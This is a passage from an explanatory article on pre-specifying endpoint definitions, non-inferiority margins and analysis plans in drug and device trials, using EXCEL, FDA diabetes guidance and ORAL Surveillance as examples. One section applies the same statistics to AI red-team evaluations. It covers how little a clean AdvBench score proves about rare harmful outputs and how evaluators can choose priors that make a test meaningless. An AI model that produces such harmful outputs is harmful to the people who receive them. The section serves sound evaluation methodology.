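- Under the trial protocol, which used CK-MB and a related enzyme, 3.9% of the scaffold group had a procedural heart attack.
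- CK-MB reached ten times the upper limit in 0.6% of patients across both groups.
- Reviewers who combined the troponin criterion with symptoms, heart tracings and images found heart attacks in 10.6% of the scaffold group and 14.2% of the metal stent group.

These last figures exceed the 6% to 8.5% that stent trials typically report for a whole composite. The count also depends on how thoroughly investigators test for events. LEADERS FREE, another stent trial, used the same "universal" definition in sicker patients and reported a rate of only 1.4%. Cavalcante and Serruys criticise trialists who adopt a definition but do not take enough blood samples to apply it.

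### The EXCEL dispute

Serruys was also one of the four principal investigators of EXCEL, where the definition of procedural heart attack led to a public fight. EXCEL enrolled 1,905 patients with a narrowing of the left main coronary artery, which supplies much of the heart. Half had stents and half had bypass surgery. Abbott, which makes the stents, paid for the trial. The primary endpoint was a composite of death, stroke or heart attack at three years, and the investigators had to rule out a rate 4.2 percentage points higher with stents.

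Under the protocol, a patient had a procedural heart attack if CK-MB rose above ten times the upper limit of normal, or above five times if a heart tracing, an X-ray of the arteries or a scan supported the diagnosis. The same rule applied after stenting and surgery. As a secondary endpoint, the protocol also listed heart attacks under the universal definition, which international cardiology societies maintain. The third edition of that definition recommends troponin over CK-MB and always requires supporting evidence. Its thresholds are five times the upper limit after stenting and ten times after surgery.

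A surgical patient whose CK-MB rises twelvefold but whose ECG and scans show nothing new has had a heart attack under the protocol but not under the universal definition. A stent patient whose CK-MB rises sixfold and whose only supporting evidence is chest pain has had one under the universal definition but not under the protocol, which doesn't accept symptoms as supporting evidence. Switching from the universal definition to the protocol's therefore tends to increase the number of heart attacks counted after surgery and reduce the number counted after stenting.

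In October 2016 the investigators reported that 15.4% of stent patients and 14.7% of surgical patients had had an event in the composite endpoint by three years. Healio's *EXCEL* (2016) reported that the upper confidence limit for the excess with stents was 4 percentage points, so stents narrowly met the 4.2-point margin. Neither the three-year article nor the five-year article of September 2019 gave heart attack rates under the universal definition.

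David Taggart, an Oxford surgeon who had chaired the trial's surgical committee, removed his name from the five-year article. In October 2019 he told a meeting of European heart surgeons that the definition had changed halfway through the trial. That December, BBC Newsnight reported on leaked three-year data. According to The Hospitalist's *Is the tide turning on the 'grubby' affair of EXCEL* (2020), the BBC and its statisticians found more heart attacks after stenting than after surgery under the universal definition, and a composite result that favoured surgery.

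The EXCEL leadership (2019) replied that the protocol definition had never changed, and that Taggart had since withdrawn the claim. They had chosen it, with his agreement, for three reasons:

- Earlier studies had linked only large rises in CK-MB to later deaths.
- One threshold for both procedures seemed fairer than two.
- Supporting evidence is harder to obtain after surgery, when patients are sedated, bandaged and already in pain from the incision, so requiring it would miss heart attacks in that group.

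They said they could not report heart attacks under the universal definition because troponin tests were optional and most hospitals had skipped them. They also said that mixing troponin and CK-MB results would be unsound, that the leaked data were unfinished, and that the extra heart attacks would not have predicted deaths.

In *Response by David Taggart, MD, PhD to the EXCEL Statement*, Taggart (2020) answered that the investigators had agreed to use the new definition alongside the universal one, as a check, and that the protocol specified both. The universal definition allows CK-MB when troponin is missing, and the trial had CK-MB results for most patients. Taggart asked why the investigators had not amended the protocol if they had decided to drop the comparison. He now argued that publishing results under only one of the two definitions amounted to changing the definition.

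The investigators were right about the primary endpoint, because they had fixed its definition in advance and kept to it. They had withheld the rates under the other definition, saying these were impossible to report, but in October 2020 Gregson, Stone and colleagues published them, using troponin where they had it and CK-MB elsewhere. Healio's *Procedural MI rates during revascularization vary widely based on definition* (2020) reports their figures alongside a similar reanalysis of SYNTAX, an earlier trial of stents against surgery.

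| Trial | Definition of procedural heart attack | After stents | After surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXCEL | EXCEL protocol | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| EXCEL | Third universal | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| SYNTAX | SYNTAX protocol | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| SYNTAX | Fourth universal | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| SYNTAX | ISCHEMIA protocol (another trial) | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| SYNTAX | EXCEL protocol | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Both differences in EXCEL are statistically significant, but in opposite directions. Changing the definition raises the count after stents from 34 to 37 and lowers the count after surgery from 56 to 20, which shifts the difference between them by 39 heart attacks. The Hospitalist reports 141 composite events after stents and 102 after surgery under the universal definition, also a gap of 39. The exact match is a coincidence, since the composite counts a patient with two events only once, but the definition accounts for nearly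 all of the gap.

The universal definition itself allowed a choice of biomarker. Gregson and colleagues applied it using troponin alone, CK-MB alone and a mixture of the two. Cardiovascular News' *EXCEL analysis supports protocol definition of procedural myocardial infarction* reports that patients given stents had significantly more procedural heart attacks when the definition used CK-MB alone or the mixture, but not when it used troponin alone.

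Gregson and colleagues still defended the protocol definition, arguing that a component should predict death equally well after either treatment. Patients who had a protocol-defined heart attack had about twice the risk of cardiovascular death over five years as those who did not, after either procedure. For heart attacks under the universal definition, the same comparison showed about 12 times the risk after surgery but barely any increase after stenting (a ratio of 1.14, with an interval from 0.35 to 3.67). This supports the view that the universal definition counts some trivial injuries after stenting. It also means the investigators had been wrong to say that the extra heart attacks did not matter, at least for surgical patients.

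The SYNTAX results weaken the defence further. A heart attack under the EXCEL definition predicted death after stenting but not after surgery, where one patient in six met the definition. Donald Cutlip, a Harvard cardiologist, concluded in an accompanying editorial that one definition may not suit both procedures. He would keep the requirement for supporting evidence after surgery and use a blood-test threshold alone after stenting.

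In December 2019, EXCEL's leadership said in a statement that the missing heart attacks would not have changed the trial's conclusions. Stone, the lead investigator, signed it. By March 2020 he had conceded much of the critics' point, calling the choice of definition a "make or break" decision and writing that a more sensitive definition might have markedly changed the conclusions.

### Deaths inside a neutral composite

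Taggart's main complaint was about deaths. At five years, the composite was 2.8 percentage points higher with stents (interval −0.9 to 6.5), and the investigators reported no significant difference. Deaths from any cause were 3.1 points higher (0.2 to 6.1). The article included this figure, but its concluding statement mentioned only the composite, although the journal's reviewers had asked for a difference in deaths to be emphasized centrally.

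The EXCEL leadership argued that death was one of about 35 secondary endpoints and would not have been significant after a correction for multiple tests. Most of the extra deaths were from cancer and infection, which surgery is unlikely to prevent, and pooled data from four trials with 4,394 patients showed no difference in five-year mortality. Taggart replied that doctors often misjudge the cause of death, particularly in a trial where everyone knows which treatment each patient had. The pooled data are the leadership's best evidence that chance played a part. Their argument about multiple testing is weaker, because correcting for it makes real harms easier to miss.

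The test also changed. At three years, the investigators tested whether stents were no more than 4.2 points worse. At five years, they tested whether the groups differed. The protocol had not specified either test for the five-year analysis. Taggart pointed out that stents would have failed the original test at five years, because the upper confidence limit of 6.5 points exceeded the 4.2-point margin.

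By March 2016, the trial's data monitoring committee had seen the gap in deaths widening after three years, according to The Hospitalist. The three-year article left out later deaths because the investigators had added a cut-off in a protocol amendment. In September 2017 the committee's chair, Lars Wallentin, asked for updated figures without a time limit, and the investigators declined. The 2018 European guidelines gave stents and surgery equal standing for patients with simpler disease. The European surgeons' association withdrew its support for that section in December 2019, citing the unpublished heart attack data and the five-year deaths, according to *EXCEL* in Cardiovascular News. The European Society of Cardiology kept the guideline but agreed in October 2020 to review it.

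### Newer comparisons of the definitions

Researchers have since compared the definitions in many more patients but have not agreed on one. *Relationship Between the Current Definitions of Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction and Clinical Outcomes* (Paolucci, Nardi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of people who had stents, mainly for stable heart disease. ARC-2 is the Academic Research Consortium's definition, and SCAI is that of a society of cardiologists who perform such procedures.

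| Definition | Troponin rise, with supporting evidence | Troponin rise alone | Share of patients | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth universal | 5 times the limit | Never enough | 10–15% | 1.5 to 2 times higher |
| ARC-2 | 35 times | Never enough | 5–10% | More than 2 times |
| SCAI | 35 times | 70 times | 5% or less | More than 3 times |

SCAI prefers CK-MB, with thresholds of 5 and 10 times the limit, and uses troponin when CK-MB is unavailable. A sensitive definition counts more events, which increases statistical power, but many of those events do patients little harm. Paolucci and colleagues caution that journals may have favoured studies that found a link with death, which would inflate the figures in the last column. They also describe a reanalysis of five-year results from SYNTAX, in which surgery had the better composite outcome under the trial's own definition or the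 universal one, but stents appeared no worse under SCAI's definition.

Leonardi, Landi and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic Implications of Evolving Universal Definitions of Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction*, compared three editions of the universal definition in 6,724 people who had stents for a heart attack or threatened heart attack. Under the second edition, 9% had a procedural heart attack, compared with 3% under each of the third and fourth. Only procedural heart attacks as defined by the fourth edition were significantly associated with death, and only in patients without the ECG pattern that signals a fully blocked artery. This is weak evidence for preferring the fourth edition to the third, because the risk ratios were 2.08 (1.00 to 4.30) for the fourth and 1.96 (0.95 to 4.06) for the third, and the two editions differed by only 11 patients (182 against 193).

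A fifth edition of the universal definition of heart attack appeared on 28 August 2026. According to Nedungadi (2026), in *Top Things to Know*, a summary for the American Heart Association, it makes procedural heart attacks a separate class, alongside primary and secondary ones. Long trials can outlast an edition. EXCEL's protocol of July 2011, for example, predates the third edition, which Gregson and colleagues eventually used. A plan that specifies only the "universal definition" lets the analyst choose among editions, so it should name one and specify whether later revisions apply.

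### Reporting the components and fixing the weights

The FDA recommends that study reports include the result for every component, because the composite result alone doesn't show which events produced it. Readers need both the number of first events of each type and the total for each type. Statisticians don't need to correct for multiple tests if these figures only help explain the composite result. A sponsor who wants to claim an effect on one component, such as fewer deaths, has to plan that test in advance and correct for the other tests.

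When experts disagree about how to define a component, investigators can plan to report the composite under more than one definition and name one as primary. The ISCHEMIA trial, which compared early procedures with drug treatment for stable heart disease, did this with two definitions of procedural heart attack. Investigators need to plan for both definitions from the start, because they can't apply one later without the blood samples and heart tracings it requires.

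Some statisticians prefer to weight the components differently, so that a death counts for more than a hospital admission. In the dilution example, giving each angina admission a weight of 0.1 makes the weighted totals 160 and 130, a ratio of 1.23. With a weight of 0.5, the totals are 280 and 250, a ratio of 1.12. An analyst who chooses a weight between 0 and 1 after seeing the results can get any ratio from 1.075 to 1.30.

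A related method ranks the components instead. The analyst compares each patient in one group with each patient in the other, first on death, then on the next outcome only if death does not separate them. Ranking avoids numerical weights, but someone still has to choose the order. Paolucci and colleagues describe one proposal that places procedural heart attacks just below spontaneous ones. They also say that researchers have mostly applied such methods to stent trials that were already finished. In a new trial, the investigators should write the components, their definitions and any weights or ranking into the protocol before enrolling the first patient.

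## Setting the margin or threshold that decides the result

Once an endpoint is precisely defined, someone still has to decide how high its value can be before the product counts as unsafe. Researchers often skip this decision and report that a drug is safe because they found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

ICH E9, a guideline from the FDA and its partners, calls it inappropriate to conclude from a nonsignificant difference that a product is no worse than its comparator. A small trial can miss even a large harm. If 6 of 500 patients on a drug have a heart attack, against 3 of 500 on the comparator, the risk ratio is 2.0 and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 8. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with anything from halving the risk to multiplying it by eight. A sponsor who wanted a nonsignificant result could make one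 more likely by enrolling fewer patients.

### How a non-inferiority test works

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new treatment is unacceptably worse, whereas an ordinary test assumes that the two treatments are equally harmful. Investigators choose the margin (the excess harm to rule out) in advance, then use the results to calculate a confidence interval for the excess. The new treatment passes only if the upper limit of the interval is below the margin. Small trials tend to fail because their intervals are wide.

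Long trials usually express the margin as a hazard ratio, which is the hazard in the drug group divided by the hazard in the comparator group. The hazard is the rate at which events occur, at a given moment, among people who have not yet had one. If 3% of comparator patients have a first event each year, a hazard ratio of 1.3 means about 3.9% of the drug group do. The calculation uses the date of each event and allows for patients who leave early. It works best when the ratio stays fairly constant throughout the trial, because a single ratio can hide a short-lived risk. For example, a drug that doubled the risk for three months and then had no effect would look almost harmless over five years.

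FDA slides published with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018) illustrate the test with four possible results, each with 611 events and a margin of 1.3.

| Events on drug | Events on comparator | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Passes at 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 265 | 346 | 0.77 (0.66–0.89) | Yes, fewer events | Yes |
| 296 | 315 | 0.94 (0.81–1.09) | No | Yes |
| 316 | 295 | 1.07 (0.92–1.25) | No | Yes |
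| 326 | 285 | 1.14 (0.98–1.33) | No | No |

An ordinary test would find "no significant difference" in any of the last three results, although the drug in the bottom row fails. A drug can also pass while being significantly more harmful. In a very large trial, the ratio might be 1.15 with an interval from 1.05 to 1.26, which shows an increase in risk that is smaller than the margin.

An equivalence test sets a limit in both directions, and the whole confidence interval has to lie between the two limits. Investigators use it when a difference in either direction would matter, such as when they compare a generic drug with the original. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against each limit. A safety trial normally needs only the upper limit, because less harm than expected is not a safety concern.

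Careless work makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Missed events and patients who stop taking the drug both make the two groups look more alike, so E9 calls for special care in these trials to limit withdrawals, missing data and departures from the protocol.

### The FDA's ceilings for diabetes drugs

The FDA approves diabetes drugs because they lower blood sugar, and before 2008 the trials included too few heart attacks and strokes to reveal much about cardiovascular risk. In 2007, a combined analysis of 42 trials suggested that the approved drug rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart attack by 43%. When the agency convened its outside advisers in July 2008, most thought an upper limit between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable, according to a later FDA background document (2018).

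In the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), issued that December, the agency set two ceilings for the upper limit of the 95% interval:

- If the limit was not below 1.8, the sponsor needed more evidence before applying for approval.
- If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the sponsor would generally have to run a further trial to show that the limit was below 1.3.
- If it was already below 1.3, a further trial was generally unnecessary.

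The FDA added that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit was below 1.8. An interval centred on 1.5 that ends at 1.8 begins at 1.25, so such a result would be good evidence that the drug does harm.

### How many events a margin requires

The number of events a trial needs depends on the margin. Suppose *D* events occur in two equal groups and the drug has no effect, so that each group has about *D*/2. The standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is then about

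√(2/*D* + 2/*D*) = 2/√*D*.

The upper limit of the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. If the true hazard ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and 90% of the time the estimate will be no more than 1.28 standard errors above zero. To have a 90% chance of passing, the trial therefore needs

(1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√*D* ≤ ln(margin),

which gives *D* = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln margin)². For a margin of 1.8, this is 42 ÷ 0.3455, or about 122 events. For 1.3, it is about 611. The FDA slides give these figures for five margins, with the follow-up needed if 3% of patients have an event each year.

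| Margin | Events needed | Patient-years needed | Highest estimate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 2,933 | 1.32 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 8,533 | 1.17 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 | 1.11 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 154,233 | 1.04 |

The lower ceiling needs five times as many events as the higher one, which is a practical reason to test it only after approval. The first test was weak as a result. With 122 events, a drug that truly raised the risk by 30% would get under the 1.8 ceiling about 44% of the time.

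The formula also assumes the drug is harmless. If the true ratio is 1.1, a trial with 611 events has only about a 54% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.3, and restoring the chance to 90% would take about 1,500 events. A sponsor who expects a slight increase in risk therefore has a strong reason to ask for a looser margin.

### What replaced the ceilings

By 2018 sponsors had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance. None of the trials showed an excess of cardiovascular events, and some showed a reduction. One of these was SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide in 3,297 patients. Novo Nordisk designed it only to rule out a ratio of 1.8, but patients on the drug had significantly fewer events than those on placebo.

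The FDA's advisers met again in October 2018. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019), most wanted to replace the two-step system, and many favoured a single ceiling before approval, such as 1.5. They voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring every new diabetes drug to rule out an unacceptable increase in risk, whether or not earlier trials had raised a concern.

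The FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020. Its replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), does not set one risk limit for all drugs. It recommends minimum amounts of testing instead: at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in late-stage trials, 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years, with set numbers of older patients and of people with heart or kidney disease. If a drug raises a concern, the sponsor may still have to collect enough events to exclude a stated risk, and the FDA expects to settle this before the late-stage trials begin. The FDA still listed the document as a draft in May 2026.

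A sponsor can meet a requirement for a minimum amount of testing whatever the results are, so the requirement is not a threshold. It also provides less information about heart attacks than the old rule did. If 1% of patients have an event each year and the comparison group is the same size as the drug group, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would produce about 80 events across both groups, enough to rule out roughly a doubling of the risk. The FDA had good reason to accept less information, since eight drugs had passed the stricter test. It also made the change openly, and for future drugs rather than for one whose results it had already seen.

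### ORAL Surveillance

The ORAL Surveillance trial shows what a fixed margin can achieve. Tofacitinib (sold as Xeljanz) is a pill for rheumatoid arthritis that dampens the immune system. When the FDA approved it in 2012, the agency required the manufacturer, Pfizer, to run this safety trial. The investigators randomised 4,362 patients aged 50 or over with at least one risk factor for heart disease to tofacitinib at 5 mg or 10 mg twice a day, or to a TNF inhibitor, an older type of arthritis drug given by injection.

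The trial's two primary endpoints were MACE in its usual form (cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke) and cancer, excluding the more common, milder skin cancers. Tofacitinib would pass on an endpoint if the upper limit for its two doses combined was below 1.8. The review *JAK inhibitors and adverse cardiovascular events* reports that regulators had agreed to this margin in advance.

Patients were followed for a median of four years. The FDA (2021) reported a hazard ratio of 1.33 for MACE (0.91 to 1.94) and 1.48 for cancer (1.04 to 2.09), so tofacitinib failed on both. *Efficacy and Safety of Filgotinib in Rheumatoid Arthritis Patients* gives the counts behind these ratios. On tofacitinib, 98 patients (3.4%) had a cardiovascular event and 122 (4.2%) had cancer, compared with 37 (2.5%) and 42 (2.9%) on the TNF inhibitor, which half as many patients took. *Janus Kinase Inhibitors in Rheumatoid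 Arthritis* reports the investigators' estimate that, over five years, there would be one extra cardiovascular event for every 113 patients treated with tofacitinib instead of a TNF inhibitor, and one extra cancer for every 55.

Under an ordinary test, the cardiovascular result would have been "no significant difference", because the confidence interval includes 1. The trial was large enough to give a harmless drug a fair chance of passing. With twice as many patients on tofacitinib as on the comparator, the 4 in the event formula becomes 4.5, so 90% power requires about 137 events, and the trial had 135.

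The FDA strengthened its most prominent warning on tofacitinib and restricted the drug to patients for whom a TNF inhibitor had failed or caused intolerable side effects. It applied the same measures to two related drugs, baricitinib and upadacitinib, which no one had tested in a similar trial.

If Pfizer had been free to choose the margin after seeing the results, a small change would have reversed the verdict.

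| Margin | MACE (upper limit 1.94) | Cancer (upper limit 2.09) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Fails | Fails |
| 1.8, as planned | Fails | Fails |
| 2.0 | Passes | Fails |
| 2.1 | Passes | Passes |

A margin of 2.0 would not have looked absurd, since the FDA's slides include it. At 2.1, the drug would have met the safety criterion for cancer even though patients taking it had significantly more cancers. A critic of the drug could also abuse the freedom to change the margin, by demanding a stricter one after a narrow pass.

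The confidence level and the list of events are also part of the threshold. With a 90% interval instead of a 95% one, the upper limit for MACE falls from 1.94 to about 1.83, just above the 1.8 limit. In *Risk of extended major adverse cardiovascular event endpoints with tofacitinib*, Buch, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) added four more kinds of event to MACE and got a ratio of 1.07 (0.79 to 1.44). That interval is well below 1.8, but they stated that the original criterion did not apply to this later analysis.

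The margin also depends on the comparator. The American College of Cardiology's *Oral Rheumatoid Arthritis Trial* (2022) notes that, without a placebo group, nobody can tell whether tofacitinib caused extra cardiovascular events or TNF inhibitors prevented some. The difference in risk is the same either way for a patient choosing between the two drugs, but which explanation is right matters a great deal to a patient who cannot take a TNF inhibitor.

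### When no failures occur

Some harms are so serious that investigators hope to see none at all. A result of zero has no ratio to compare with a margin, but it still has an upper confidence limit. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

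(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if a trial records no cases of an adverse event, the upper 95% confidence limit for the event's true rate is about 3 divided by the number of patients. If none of 1,500 patients develops liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher, investigators need about 30,000 patients and no cases.

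A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so with one case in 30,000 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,300. The investigators then need about 47,000 patients to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, and they will be tempted to find a reason not to count the one case. A plan should specify in advance what counts as a failure and whether testing can continue after one.

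### Red-team tests of AI models

In a red-team test, people or programs try to make an AI model produce something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon. Developers often report that the model produced no harmful outputs. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Kaur worked out how much such a result proves.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A perfect score is therefore useful evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of a perfect score, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 95% chance. A test would need 29,956 prompts to keep the second model's chance of a perfect score below 5%. If that model received a million such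 requests, it would comply with about 100.

These figures are correct only if the prompts are independent, which they rarely are. Test designers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between responses within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 30,000 prompts carry about as much information as 8,800 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but assuming independence certainly overstates how much information the prompts carry.

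The choice of unit can also change the result. Anthropic sampled five Claude 2 responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses to 4 of the prompts, or 1.2%. It did not publish the number of harmful responses, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

Kaur also proposes a way to derive the pass mark instead of picking a round number. The evaluator compares the possibility that the model fails at some worrying rate with the possibility that it fails at half that rate. A clean result on AdvBench divides the odds of the first possibility by about 14 if the worrying rate is 1%, but only by about 1.3 if it is 0.1%. For the model to pass, a clean result must divide the odds by at least *L* × *O*, where *O* is the prior odds that the model is unsafe and *L* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model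 than to delay a safe one.

Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. Those odds must fall by a factor of 100 before the regulator approves the release. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if the worrying failure rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

This makes the reasoning explicit, but evaluators can still choose the inputs. With the same costs, an evaluator who sets the prior odds at 1 to 100 gets a required factor of 1, which means the test doesn't need to provide any evidence. The plan therefore also has to state the prior odds and the cost ratio, with reasons, before anyone sees the scores.

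For very rare failures, Kaur argues that developers should stop building larger prompt sets and rely on other evidence. Skilled attackers who adapt to the model's answers can be far more informative. Suppose a team's attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attack then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to lower the odds as much. The whole attack counts as one trial, however many messages the team sends. The team has to establish the 90% figure by trying the attack on a model known to be unsafe, and few developers publish such a check.

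Kaur recommends that developers register four things before they decide whether to release a model: the categories of harm, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the method of choosing prompts, and the criteria for the decision. A developer who hasn't registered the failure rates can run 520 prompts, see no failures, and present the result as evidence about a danger that the test had almost no chance of finding. Registering those rates lets readers see before the test starts whether it is too small. Registration cannot ensure that the prompts resemble what attackers will send, and the 3/*n* limit applies only to prompts like those in the test.

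### Who should set the margin, and on what grounds

E9 describes the margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference and requires a clinical justification for it. When a trial tests whether a new drug works as well as an old one, earlier trials provide a starting point. *Through the looking glass* explains that the FDA first estimates the old drug's whole advantage over placebo, then decides how much of that advantage would be acceptable to lose. A margin for harm has no such natural limit. It depends on how serious the harm is, how many people will be exposed to it, what benefit they get in return, and what other treatments they could take.

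A margin stated only as a ratio doesn't show how many extra events it allows. Where 3% of patients have a cardiovascular event each year, a hazard ratio of 1.8 means about 24 extra events per 1,000 patients annually. Where only 0.3% do, it means between two and three. If the margin is a difference in percentage points, the relative increase it allows depends on the comparator group's event rate. If investigators expect 10% of that group to have an event and allow 4 extra points, they accept a 40% increase. If the actual rate turns out to be 5%, the same 4 points allow an 80% increase. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* recalculated margins from the actual event rates and found that the result changed in one trial in four. The paper suggests that investigators set both kinds of margin.

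Cost also affects the margin. Almost nobody can afford the 154,233 patient-years needed to rule out a 10% increase in risk, so a margin is usually a compromise between the increase patients should accept and the increase a trial can realistically rule out. Investigators should state which consideration decided it. Otherwise readers may mistake a margin of 1.8 for a medical judgement that an 80% increase in heart attacks is tolerable.

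Sponsors usually propose the margin, and a wide one is cheaper to test and easier to meet. *Regulatory Scientific Advice on Non-Inferiority Drug Trials* reviewed the European Medicines Agency's advice to companies in 2008 and 2009. In 40% of its responses about margins, the agency recommended a stricter one. This is a good reason to have someone other than the sponsor approve the margin, ideally with advice from patients, who bear the risk. AI developers, by contrast, generally write the capability thresholds for their own models. Kaur suggests that independent evaluators should at least judge whether a test is large and varied enough to support the developer's claim.

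Whoever sets the margin should also write down what happens if the product fails to meet it. The FDA's 2008 guidance did this by attaching a consequence to each range of results. Otherwise, a developer can keep the threshold unchanged, exceed it, and then decide that the result calls only for further study.

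## Locking the plan and changing it before unblinding

Investigators fix the plan for a trial in stages. Each stage reduces what they can still change and makes a change easier to notice.

### The order of the locks

| Step | What it fixes | Who can still change it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, before the first participant joins | Endpoints, margin and main features of the analysis | The steering committee, through a dated amendment |
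| Registry entry, also before the first participant | A public summary of the main endpoints | The sponsor, although registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov keep earlier versions |
| Statistical analysis plan, often finished during the trial | How the statisticians compute and test each endpoint | The statisticians and steering committee, until unblinding |
| Blind review, after the last visit | How the analysis treats missing values, odd readings and breaches of the protocol | The same people, until unblinding |
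| Database lock | The data | Data managers, who must document any unlocking |
| Unblinding | Nothing new, but the results by group become visible | Nobody, if the analysis is to count as confirmatory |

According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to the current standard for trial reports, the steering committee, which makes a trial's executive decisions, should sign off the protocol before anyone assigns participants to groups. *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, the matching standard for protocols, lists four details to give for each outcome: what staff measure, which form of the measurement is analysed (such as the final value or the change from the start), how each group's results are summarised, and the time point.

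A registry entry is public but brief. Since September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has had a policy of considering trials for publication only if they were registered before the first participant enrolled. The CONSORT guide warns that entries often leave key points ambiguous. An entry that lists "heart attack at three years" leaves open which of the competing definitions of a procedural heart attack applies, so the guide calls for the full protocol and analysis plan to be accessible too.

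The FDA's E9 guidance sets the deadline for the analysis plan at the breaking of the blind, while the CONSORT guide sets it at the closing of the dataset. In a double-blind trial, the two dates are usually close together. An open-label trial has no blind to break, because patients and doctors know who is taking what, so the safest deadline is the day before anyone first tabulates events by group.

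During the blind review, statisticians examine the data without knowing which treatment each group received. They may find that one laboratory reported troponin in different units, or that a hospital skipped a visit. Under E9, they can address such problems by updating the analysis plan, but a change to a principal feature of the protocol needs an amendment. For a safety endpoint, the definition of the event is surely a principal feature. Deciding to stop counting heart attacks that were recorded as "chest pain" would therefore need an amendment, even if it seemed like a minor data correction.

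Data managers then settle the last queries and lock the data by removing everyone's permission to edit it. The lock matters because reclassifying a single case can decide a close result. The statisticians should attach the list of treatment assignments to the data only after the lock.

### Who sees results while the trial is running

Someone has to compare the groups before the trial ends to watch for harm. E9 distinguishes these comparisons from quality control, such as checking recruitment and missed visits, which the sponsor can do without knowing how the groups compare. For many trials, especially those with major public health significance, E9 recommends giving the comparisons to a data monitoring committee from outside the sponsor.

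The committee meets at intervals, reviews harms and the main outcomes by group, and recommends that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. It generally needs stronger evidence to stop for benefit than for harm. Investigators learn only the decision. The committee keeps minutes that include the interim results, so reviewers can later check what its members knew and when. The FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) adds that the people who prepare the committee's tables should work separately from those who run the trial.

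Committee members should not choose a trial's endpoints, even though they know more than anyone about the harms emerging in it. With two independent definitions and 80% power for each, picking the more reassuring one at the end raises the chance of missing a real harm from 20% to 36%, as calculated earlier. Picking halfway through, when half the events are in, raises it to about 31% if the analysis then uses all the data. Most of the increase remains because the first half of the data is still part of the final result.

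*When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed* (Evans, 2007) describes one remedy for very large trials, in which investigators use the first stage to choose an endpoint and then test it only on data collected afterwards. This removes the bias but discards evidence. In the example above, a test on the second half of the data alone would miss the harm about 49% of the time. For a safety endpoint, this remedy is worse than the bias unless the investigators enlarge the trial.

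The EQUATOR Network's *10. Changes to trial protocol*, which explains the CONSORT rules, notes that some committees have authority to recommend changes to the protocol after seeing results by group. That authority makes sense for protecting patients. A committee that sees liver damage can ask for more blood tests or a lower dose without changing the definition of liver damage. If the endpoint itself may need changing, Evans suggests an outside advisory panel that has seen none of the trial's data.

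In the VIGOR trial, the committee knew of a cardiovascular trend, and that knowledge could affect the plan through the choice of a cut-off date, even if no one changed the definition of a heart attack.

### How results leak

Investigators may be able to suspect a difference between groups from pooled figures, which combine them. Suppose they expect 2% of the comparator group to have a heart attack, and halfway through they learn that 4% of all participants have had one. If the two groups are equal in size and the comparator group is behaving as expected, the rate on the drug must be 6%. The patients may instead be sicker than planned, but someone choosing a new endpoint now has a reason to suspect the drug.

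The FDA's 2019 guidance treats any analysis that separates the groups as comparative, even if they are labelled A and B to hide which one received the drug. A doctor who recognises the drug's side effects in patients can often guess which group received it.

Changes to the trial can also reveal results. Some trials have a rule that raises the target number of participants according to the interim difference between groups, so anyone who knows the rule and the new target can work out the difference. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an ICH draft, suggests precautions such as allowing only a few possible targets, keeping the details of the rule in a confidential document, and telling hospitals only that recruitment is unfinished.

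Evans describes a similar effect when investigators announce a new endpoint. Doctors and patients may infer that the treatment is failing and become less willing to take part. If the new endpoint concerns safety, they might infer that the drug is dangerous, and doctors might then look harder for the harm being measured.

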